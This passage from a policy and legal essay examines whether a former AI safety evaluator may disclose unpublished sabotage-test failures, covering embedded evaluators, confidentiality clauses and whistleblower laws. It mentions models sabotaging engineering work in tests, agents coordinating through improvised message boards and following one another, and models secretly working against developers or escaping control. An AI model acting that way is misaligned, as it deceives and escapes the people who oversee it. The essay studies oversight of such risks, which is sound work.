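The investigators also acknowledged that, while drafting their report and negotiating redactions, they knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. A government inspector with a right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because they would not need to be invited.

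### The remedies on offer in December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December, both companies had these "embedded evaluators" at work or under contract, but on very different terms.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limit |
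|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people for the whole company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, and restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run |
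| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor training | Findings go primarily to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what this view requires. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, so an employee who knew about the long runs could tell METR about them. Other evaluators have less freedom, and SecureBio, a nonprofit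 that reviews biological risks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

As thezvi points out, the OpenAI agreements give evaluators much less access than employees have. The four evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce seems the most likely to notice that a team had stopped its runs too early, because it will look at test coverage.

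All of these terms depend on negotiation. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Within days, its talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. In the accord signed at the White House in September, AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is also voluntary.

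A law would be harder to renegotiate. Illinois has a frontier safety law with an audit requirement that starts in 2028, too late to help anyone judge a model on sale in 2026. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would set national rules, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's support for outside reviews in September. The newsletter writer amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, describes two kinds of check in the bill:

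- Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and independent auditors would check every year whether they had followed it.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also hire verification organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. These would judge whether the plan was good enough in the first place.

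The difference between an auditor and a verification organisation would matter to the former evaluator. If the developer's plan required a sabotage test but did not specify how long the runs should last, an auditor could find that stopping 1,000 runs early complied with the plan. A verification organisation could object that a test with such short runs did not keep the risk acceptably low. It would still have to decide how long the runs should last, and no agreed standard exists. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, likes that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. It also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

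The bill's prospects were uncertain in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House might vote in December on a package including it. By late November there was no sign of the hearing. Democrats will take control of the committee in January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026), and any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress will lapse. Supporters could reintroduce it, and one of its original backers, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat. Her office says the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal rules. If it passed, Illinois's audits might therefore never begin in their present form.

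### Evaluators who do not know where to look

An evaluator who depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it, and one who also depends on it for money has more reason to hesitate. Anthropic is paying directly for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work anyway, but readers will find it harder to trust a favourable report.

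Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can examine only part of a developer's work. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Suppose a company has records of 200 safety tests and a small team can study 20 of them properly. If the team chooses at random, it has a 10% chance of picking any particular test, such as one for sabotage. A sensible team would improve those odds by starting with the most dangerous subjects, but a former employee could tell it which records to check.

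The Hugging Face investigation supports this point. The attack had a victim outside OpenAI, so everyone knew there was something to investigate, but the investigators still learned a good deal from talking to staff. Several researchers told them that since at least May the models had tended to create improvised message boards. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope. The failures in the sabotage test have no outside victim so far, so a tip from an insider is even more important there.

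Defenders of the view could accept all this and still deny that it puts much of a burden on the former employee. She would be a source for an investigation, much as a witness helps the police without having to solve the crime.

### What she owes before the checks exist

When a developer fails to support its safety claim, a former evaluator has a limited duty to tell someone with access which records to request. She does not have to prove the claim false, or ruin herself trying. Similarly, a sunbather who sees that the lifeguard has fallen asleep should at least wake him, but she does not have to take over his whole job.

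She could do this in one sentence, by suggesting that the evaluator ask for all the sabotage runs, including any that continued to full length. The sentence contains no failure rate and no task that an attacker could use. It might still breach her confidentiality agreement, because it hints that such runs exist. But it would probably harm her much less than a newspaper interview would, and it would likely do more good, because the evaluator can look at the logs.

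METR would be an obvious organisation for a former Anthropic employee to tell, although the company's encouragement to share information is addressed to employees. OpenAI's rule limiting Apollo to authorised staff presumably excludes former employees. Both companies could easily improve this by letting former employees contact the embedded evaluators, and it is hard to see a good reason to refuse.

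This view has less to offer the many former employees who will have no such evaluator to contact. Their company may have none, the pilot may have ended, or a new audit law could come into force years after the model is retired. Without revealing anything secret, a former employee can still join Adler and Robinson in calling for better checks, or point out that nobody outside has tested the published figure. This may improve the next system card, but it does not tell the model's present customers about the 9 failures. If she has good reason to think those customers are in serious danger, it is not enough for her to say that an institution should have warned them when she knows that the institution does not yet exist.

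## Whether a contract can forbid a safety warning

Even a one-sentence tip to an outside evaluator might breach the former employee's confidentiality agreement. In both the United States and Britain, such an agreement generally cannot stop her from reporting a suspected breach of the law to the right authority. It is more likely to stop her from telling a newspaper, and it may frighten her out of doing either. Even a void clause, which no court would enforce, can keep people quiet because they don't know it is void or can't afford to prove it. A company may also never enforce a clause that is valid.

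### When American courts set a promise aside

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, courts weigh the interest in enforcing the term against the policy it conflicts with. The interest in enforcement includes what the parties reasonably expected and what either would lose if the term failed. The policy counts for more if statutes and earlier judgments support it, if refusing to enforce the term would further it, and if serious or deliberate misconduct was closely connected to the term. The term fails only if the policy *clearly* outweighs the interest in enforcement, so courts should side with the company in close cases.

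The policy is strongest when a promise would hide a crime or something close to one. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the operators of an oil well hired a firm to survey the well's path, and the firm promised to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted and ended under the neighbours' land. The firm told the neighbours, and a federal appeals court would not let the operators sue it for breaking its promise. Like the surveyors, the invented evaluator has a measurement that the people who paid for it would prefer to hide. But taking a neighbour's oil is plainly unlawful, while it is uncertain whether leaving the long runs out of a system card breaks any law. Without a statute on her side, she would find it harder to show that the policy is strong.

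Courts also look at how much the employee took. Mary Cafasso, who accused General Dynamics C4 Systems of defrauding the government, copied almost 11 gigabytes of the company's files before she left. In 2011, a federal appeals court saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one, because she had copied far more than she could justify. The company won its claim for breach of contract. The evaluator would avoid this problem because she took nothing. But taking the documents that De George's theory requires could weaken her legal position unless she chose them carefully.

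The balance probably depends on whom she tells. If she reports the 9 failures to a state attorney general, the company loses little, because officials can keep her report confidential and find out whether she is right. A newspaper story also serves public safety, but the company cannot get its secrecy back, even if she turns out to be wrong. A judge could reasonably enforce the agreement if she goes to a newspaper but not if she goes to the attorney general.

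An employee who wants to know in advance whether a contract forbids a warning may wait years for an answer. In 2016, an anonymous employee challenged Google's confidentiality agreements in a California court, partly because he said they blocked whistleblowing. The judge ruled in January 2022 that the agreements were too broad, according to a report reproduced in Outten & Golden's *Doe v Google confidentiality agreements break labor law*. He found that they kept staff from describing their work to other potential employers, which amounted to a ban on competing, and California prohibits such bans. The judge declined to rule on whistleblowing, so the employee still did not know whether the agreements could stop him from giving a warning.

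### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (text on govinfo) settles part of the matter. An individual is not liable "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act also grants immunity for court filings made under seal. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided that she keeps it out of the public record.

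Disclosure to a newspaper fails every part of the main test. A reporter is neither an official nor an attorney, publication is not confidential, and a former employee who wants to warn customers is not acting solely to report a violation of law. An outside evaluator such as METR doesn't qualify as a recipient either, even though it may be much better than an official at reading the logs. The former employee could give the details to a lawyer, but the immunity would not cover the lawyer passing them to METR merely because METR understands sabotage tests.

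Courts have applied the immunity. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a dismissed manager who had kept company trade secrets and passed some of them to her attorney. The court found this disclosure consistent with the immunity because she had made it under a court order. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* reports a later reading under which the immunity also defeats claims based on a state's trade secret law, so a company would not be able to avoid it by suing under a state statute.

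The company may be able to avoid the immunity by suing for breach of contract, which the immunity's wording does not mention. Hrdy and Seaman explain in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* that confidentiality agreements can cover much more than trade secrets, including information whose secrecy has no commercial value. The 9 failures may well fall into this category. If so, the company has no trade-secret claim for the immunity to defeat, and its contract claim is unaffected. The immunity is more useful to an employee whose report has to describe a valuable training method, which could be a trade secret.

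The Act also requires employers to mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. An employer that leaves it out cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act. The penalty is mild, but the requirement is sensible because an immunity won't encourage employees to speak if they haven't heard of it.

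### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, prohibits any action to impede someone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, notes that this includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

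A company can break the SEC's whistleblower rule without suing anybody. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the promise had kept from reporting, but it treated the wording itself as a violation because it might have discouraged someone.

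On 1 July 2024, "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking him to investigate OpenAI under this rule. Their letter became public on 13 July, along with Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a statement by their lawyers. They complained of several terms:

- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024).
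- Employees had to give up any right to a whistleblower award, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported.
- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* adds that the lawyers also thought OpenAI might have broken the trade-secret law described above.

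Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the Associated Press. In the AP's report, published by ABC News as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect". Grassley (2024) then wrote to Sam Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. These were accusations, made by the whistleblowers' lawyers and a senator who has long campaigned on the subject. But if the terms read as the letter described, they look worse under the rule than KBR's did. OpenAI's January 2026 policy lets staff go to the SEC without telling the company first, so at least on paper they no longer need its consent.

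The term that makes employees give up whistleblower awards also matters, because an award can replace what a whistleblower loses. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. If it collected a $20 million penalty, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, which is at least as much as the equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms.

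The rule has become less useful since 2024. Debevoise reports that the SEC has put less emphasis on enforcing it under the Trump administration, and that awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. According to Bullock and Arnold, the programme had paid more than $2.2 billion since 2012, or roughly $170 million a year. Debevoise suggests that stricter scrutiny of claims explains some of the fall. It also warns its clients that they could face claims under a later administration, because the time limit for bringing fraud cases extends beyond the current one. That gives companies some reason to keep their contracts within the rule, but it does little to help an employee who has to decide this year whether to give a warning.

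Even with vigorous enforcement, the rule would help the evaluator only if she told the SEC about the omission from the system card, and only if that omission might have violated securities law, for example by misleading investors about the product. The rule does not stop the company from threatening her for speaking to a newspaper.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Section 43J of Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers any agreement between a worker and an employer. The Act counts former workers as workers. Under the text in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), a provision is void only to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on what it reveals and who receives it, and the tests are stricter for going to the press than for telling the employer.

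In October 2026, two people who had left Google DeepMind in London over Google's military work spoke publicly about lifetime restrictions on criticising the company. On 21 October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned. According to IBTimes UK, she said that in principle she could never criticise Google in her lifetime. The same day, Andreas Kirsch posted his own lifetime clause and complained that it had no exemption for protected disclosures. Dozens of current staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984". Liguori's interview led staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause.

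Section 43J applies whether or not a contract mentions it, so omitting the exemption did not strengthen Kirsch's agreement, but it did make the agreement misleading. An employee who read "forever" and did not know the Act would have concluded that she could never say anything critical to anyone. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes Kirsch's claim that their contracts make staff "scared to speak out" about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare.

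The section also does not clearly cover what Liguori and Kirsch said in public. In Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Liguori says that the company's push into military systems makes her "feel ashamed to work at Google". This is a moral judgement, whereas a protected disclosure must contain information that tends to show a crime, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other failures. Kirsch came closer when he told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in classified settings, but he was mostly assessing arrangements that others had already reported. Google could argue that its clause validly covered both statements. A former employee who disclosed an unpublished test result would be in a stronger position than either, because she would be revealing a fact.

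Google did not make that argument. The promise an executive made to staff on 30 October covers people who leave, and the change to Google's terms covers only new hires. According to NDTV's summary of a *Washington Post* report, current employees told the *Post* that the company should also remove the clause from existing contracts. One defended speaking publicly about AI, saying that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms".

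The staff have good reason to want an amendment. Under the English doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can hold a company to a clear promise not to enforce its legal rights if somebody has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. A researcher who resigned in November and criticised Google the next day could use this defence. But the doctrine often only suspends a right, and a company may be able to revive it by giving reasonable notice. She would also have to prove exactly what the executive had promised in an internal message. A one-page amendment would avoid these problems, and Google would give up almost nothing by agreeing to it if it intends to keep its promise.

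Parliament has given more generous protection to allegations of harassment or discrimination. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will make confidentiality clauses unenforceable where they prevent workers from making such allegations, according to Thompsons, a law firm for trade unions. The change takes effect in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. It does not help a former employee who wants to describe a dangerous model, because she must still bring her statement within section 43J.

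Section 43J also leaves a gap for outside evaluators. It covers agreements between a worker and an employer, but an evaluation organisation usually signs its confidentiality agreement with the developer whose model it is testing. A tester who works for that organisation may be able to make a protected disclosure, while the organisation itself is still bound by the developer's terms.

### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

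Google publicly backed down within days, but Meta enforced a similar clause just as quickly. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, appeared in the United States on 11 March 2025. The next day, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta would probably win its claim against her. He ordered her to stop promoting the book, stop making disparaging remarks, and do what she could to prevent its further publication. She had not appeared at the hearing. The order was temporary, pending a full arbitration, and the arbitrator did not decide whether her account was true.

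Nobody had to persuade a judge in open court, and the public read the ruling because Meta chose to release it. The speed matters most, because an emergency order needs only a signed agreement and a likely breach, while an argument that a clause is void on public policy grounds needs evidence about the danger, the company's conduct and the interests on each side, which the parties may take years to prepare. By the time a full hearing can consider the public interest, the weeks of public attention have passed.

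The order failed to keep Wynn-Williams's account from the public, however, and may have helped to sell her book. The clause bound only the person who had signed it, so her publisher kept selling the book, which became a bestseller. In April, she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee.

A former safety evaluator could not count on the same result. Readers can understand a memoir without further explanation from its author, and they can compare it with what other people remember. The claim that a model failed 9 of 100 long runs would immediately raise questions about which version the team tested and how hard the tasks were. If an arbitrator ordered the evaluator to stop talking the day after the story appeared, the company could keep answering those questions and she could not. Such an order does more harm when outsiders cannot test the claim, because her answers are nearly all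 they have to go on.

### How a void clause still deters

In the disputes over these clauses, three questions did not have the same answer: whether the clause was void, whether the company enforced it, and whether it deterred anyone.

| Clause | Is it void? | Has the company enforced it? | Has it deterred anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms, until 2024 | Uncertain, since OpenAI withdrew them before any known ruling | OpenAI says never | Probably, since hundreds of people may have signed |
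| Google DeepMind's lifetime clause | Only so far as it blocks protected disclosures | Google has promised not to, against leavers | Staff say so, but Liguori and Kirsch spoke anyway |
| Meta's clause with Wynn-Williams | An arbitrator thought Meta would probably win | Yes, the day after publication | It didn't stop the book, but the order stopped her promoting it |

A void clause can still deter a former employee from speaking, partly because she would have to pay to defend a lawsuit even if she were sure to win. Her expected cost of speaking is roughly *p* × (*D* + *q* × *L*), where *p* is the chance that the company sues, *D* the cost of defending the case, *q* the chance of losing it and *L* the damages. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a lawsuit, the defence costs $300,000, and she has a 10% chance of losing and then owing $1 million. Her expected cost is 0.2 × ($300,000 + $100,000),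 or $80,000. If the clause is certainly void, she can't lose, but her expected cost falls only to $60,000. If she still has a 10% chance of losing, but the company makes a believable promise not to enforce the clause and the chance of a lawsuit falls to 2%, her expected cost is $8,000.

These figures are invented, and they exaggerate the difference somewhat, since a company that is sure to lose will sue less often. In England, the losing side also usually pays most of the winner's costs. The calculation still suggests that Google's promise did more for people who had already left than a legal opinion that the clause was void would have. But such a promise depends on the company's goodwill. Bullock and Arnold made this point about OpenAI's retreat in 2024, which neither changed the law that had let OpenAI propose its terms nor stopped other developers from proposing similar ones. They support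 a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, under which no contract could waive the rights it creates. A clear rule of this kind would help former employees defeat lawsuits and would also discourage companies from filing them.

The other remedy is to penalise companies for using the wording at all, as the SEC did with KBR. The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency for labour law, did this with severance agreements in 2023. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the board ruled against even offering certain confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, because the offer itself could coerce workers. One of the terms barred any public statement that "could disparage or harm the image of Employer", which would include an accurate failure rate. But the labour law behind the ruling protects employees who act together over their working conditions, and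 it excludes supervisors, so it may not cover an evaluator acting alone to warn customers.

### What an unenforceable promise is still worth

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce promises for reasons that have little to do with right and wrong. For example, a lender who waits too long to sue will lose the case, but the borrower still ought to repay the money. So an evaluator who knows that no court would stop her from speaking has to ask why before she concludes that she is morally free to speak.

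If the law voids the promise because it would hide a danger from the people it threatens, then the promise has no moral force either. Two people cannot create an obligation to deceive a third by agreeing to it, just as a bookkeeper cannot bind herself to help with a fraud. A promise also normally binds because it entitles somebody to rely on it. An employer in Britain knows, or should know, that section 43J overrides its contracts, so it was not entitled to rely on its staff to conceal matters that the law lets them reveal.

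Defenders of confidentiality can object that this is a legalistic view of honour. The evaluator knew what the agreement said when she signed it, and the company may have shown her more because it trusted her. The objection is good where the company had a fair reason to expect silence, as it did about training methods and colleagues' private remarks. It is weaker for the 9 failures, because the company did not need readers of its system card to believe a misleading rate and could have avoided the conflict by adding one line to the card.

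A promise also has less moral force if the company gave nothing for it. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum contributor argued that OpenAI's exit terms were unenforceable because they surprised people and gave them nothing new in return. The contributor had not seen the contracts, so this is weak evidence about the law, though the moral point stands. But someone who accepted severance pay in exchange for silence, and later decides she has to speak, may owe some of the money back even if she is right to speak.

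A promise not to enforce a clause does not quite release anyone from it. Google has gone further than such a promise by no longer asking new hires to stay silent after they leave, and it is hard to see why it needs more from people who joined earlier. One DeepMind employee thought that an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people". A lawyer may instead have copied the clause from an old template without anyone rereading it, but that explanation becomes less convincing the longer Google leaves the clause in existing contracts after its own staff have objected. Employees have no moral duty to obey a clause that a company keeps in order to frighten them.

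Non-disparagement clauses are much harder to justify than confidentiality agreements. A clause that stops the evaluator from calling a public system card careless protects no secret and only keeps an informed opinion from people who are deciding whether to trust the company. Her confidentiality agreement does protect real secrets, so she has reason to prefer a listener who can keep them and to leave out anything the warning does not need.

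The contract may also be valid. An American court might well enforce her agreement against a newspaper interview, even if customers were in danger and every official had ignored her. A valid contract still doesn't cancel her duty to those customers. But if she decided that she had to speak, she would be breaking a promise the company could legally enforce, and she should expect it to sue her and perhaps win.

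## Whether the law protects warnings about dangers that are not illegal

A whistleblower law can override an otherwise valid contract, but many such laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. A developer does not necessarily break the law by running a weak safety test or describing a good one misleadingly. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a violation of a law or regulation to a government agency or within the company, but it does not protect one who reports only that a model is dangerous. The signatories of the 2024 letter on a right to warn complained about this gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that it remains for most private employees in the United States.

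Some laws protect reports of dangers that are not illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite federal laws for civil servants and railway workers, and an Illinois law that covers reports made in the good-faith belief that there is a "substantial and specific danger". New York has a similar law, which extends to former employees. Illinois and New York both protect such reports, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that does.

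Three laws and one bill matter most to a former safety evaluator. California's *SB 53* has been in force since January 2026. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still pending. The EU Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019 and has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Britain's rules are in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU Directive | Britain |
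|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover former employees? | It does not mention them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must someone have broken a law? | No, if the danger is catastrophic | No, if the company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Yes, or defeated the law's purpose | No, if someone's health or safety is in danger |
| What must the person believe? | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief, with a stricter test for going outside the company |
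| Who may receive the report? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues | Congress, federal authorities or a superior | The company, a national authority or an EU body | The employer, a legal adviser or a designated regulator |
| Can it protect a public warning? | No | No | Yes, under Article 15 | Yes, under section 43G or 43H |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to adopt or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a "covered employee" from making a protected report, and it forbids retaliation for making one. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The invented evaluator fitted this description while she worked for the developer. The protections would not cover a colleague in marketing who read the results of the long runs. They would not cover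 a contractor either, because legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections during debate, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The definition does not mention former employees, but a court might include them anyway. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), the US Supreme Court read "employees" in a federal discrimination law to include former employees, partly because companies could otherwise punish people freely after they left. The evaluator could also argue that she was a covered employee when the company made her sign the confidentiality agreement, and that SB 53 does not let the company silence covered employees. Both arguments are reasonable, but relying on either before a court has accepted it would be risky for her.

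If SB 53 does cover her, she can qualify for protection in two ways. One is to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The California Labor Code's *§ 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behavior, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

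This threshold is high. A model that secretly damages engineering work might be evading its user's control, but a foreseeable accident that would kill 40 people would not meet it, and neither would a hundred separate accidents that kill one person each. The evaluator knows how often the model sabotaged its work in a test, but can infer little from that about how many people a single act of sabotage might hurt.

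Her other, better option is to report a violation of SB 53 itself. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company used the sabotage test to judge catastrophic risk, then publishing the 2 failures in 1,000 short runs while omitting the 9 in 100 long ones may be illegal. She would need to show only that she had reasonable cause to believe the company had misled its readers about that risk, not that the model could kill 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this option when they describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

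The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the company could argue in its defence that its staff considered the long runs a poor test. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because cutting runs short breaks the law only if the company's framework promised full-length runs. Bullock and Arnold warned in 2025 that protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 partly avoids this problem, because its protection for reports of catastrophic danger does not depend on what the company promised.

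Once she has left, the evaluator has no superior to report to, so in practice she would go to the attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 does not protect a tip to METR or a newspaper. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel where covered employees can report what they believe in good faith to be a danger or a violation. Mondaq's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* adds that the company must give the person who reported monthly updates on what it is doing. That would be much better than a policy with no deadline for safety concerns, but it is again unclear whether "employee" includes a former employee.

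Congress could also remove these protections. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden SB 53. After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said it would change the language on state laws. If a federal law replaced all of SB 53 and had no whistleblower section, staff in California would be left mainly with section 1102.5, which protects a warning only if it concerns suspected lawbreaking.

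### The federal bill

The federal bill explicitly covers current and former employees of AI companies, as well as independent contractors. It protects reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of security lapses that might let foreign entities obtain the technology. It also protects reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) presents the bill as an answer to the exit and confidentiality agreements that discourage people from going to the government.

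Courts already have experience with this test, because it comes from the law for federal civil servants. In 2008, a federal appeals court applied it to Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police who had warned that staff shortages were endangering the public. The court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be. The evaluator's case is strong on timing, because the model is on sale, and fairly strong on seriousness. It is weaker on likelihood, because testers choose tasks that may provoke sabotage. She would also need to believe that the company had failed to respond, which is hard to know from outside. But the bill requires only that her belief be reasonable, so she could qualify even if the company had quietly repaired the model.

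The remedies in the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* suit people who lose their jobs. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary of the bill, a whistleblower would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue if it did not act. She could win reinstatement and double back pay, but neither is much use to someone who resigned, whose losses are more likely to involve equity. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. They want the law to state that compensation includes equity. For a former employee, the most useful part of the bill is probably still its ban on contracts that waive her rights.

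The bill would not protect a worker who gives a newspaper interview, since Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists the recipients as Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss. Ganz and Koch, who otherwise favour strong protection, recommend against protecting public disclosures in American law because doing so would be "unprecedented in the US". This is not quite right. In 2003, the air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from overnight flights to save money. The government dismissed him in 2006, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law for civil servants could protect what he had done. Similar protection for private employees would be new, but MacLean's case is a precedent for protecting public warnings about a danger that is not a crime.

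The bill has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

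In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any single senator can stop. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), dated 5 November, still describes the bill as pending and does not name an objector. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was presumably the Democrat Mark Warner's (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), but it is unclear whether the other was Grassley's. Wider bipartisan talks on AI safety had also stalled by then (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

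The November election probably improved the prospects for a law like this, but the current bill will still lapse if this Congress does not pass it, and its supporters would then have to start again. Democrats won both chambers, and from January they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and run the committee that has had the bill since 2025. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Supporters of a new bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then the signature of a president who called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September. Control of the chamber may matter less to this bill than to other AI bills, because its six original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. Adding the measure to the defence bill would be faster,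 though the push to add technology measures to that bill in November concerned chip exports to China.

### The EU Directive and Article 15

The EU Directive protects people who learned about a breach through their work, including people whose job has since ended. It covers volunteers and, like the federal bill but unlike SB 53, independent contractors. The AI Act extended the Directive to cover breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026.

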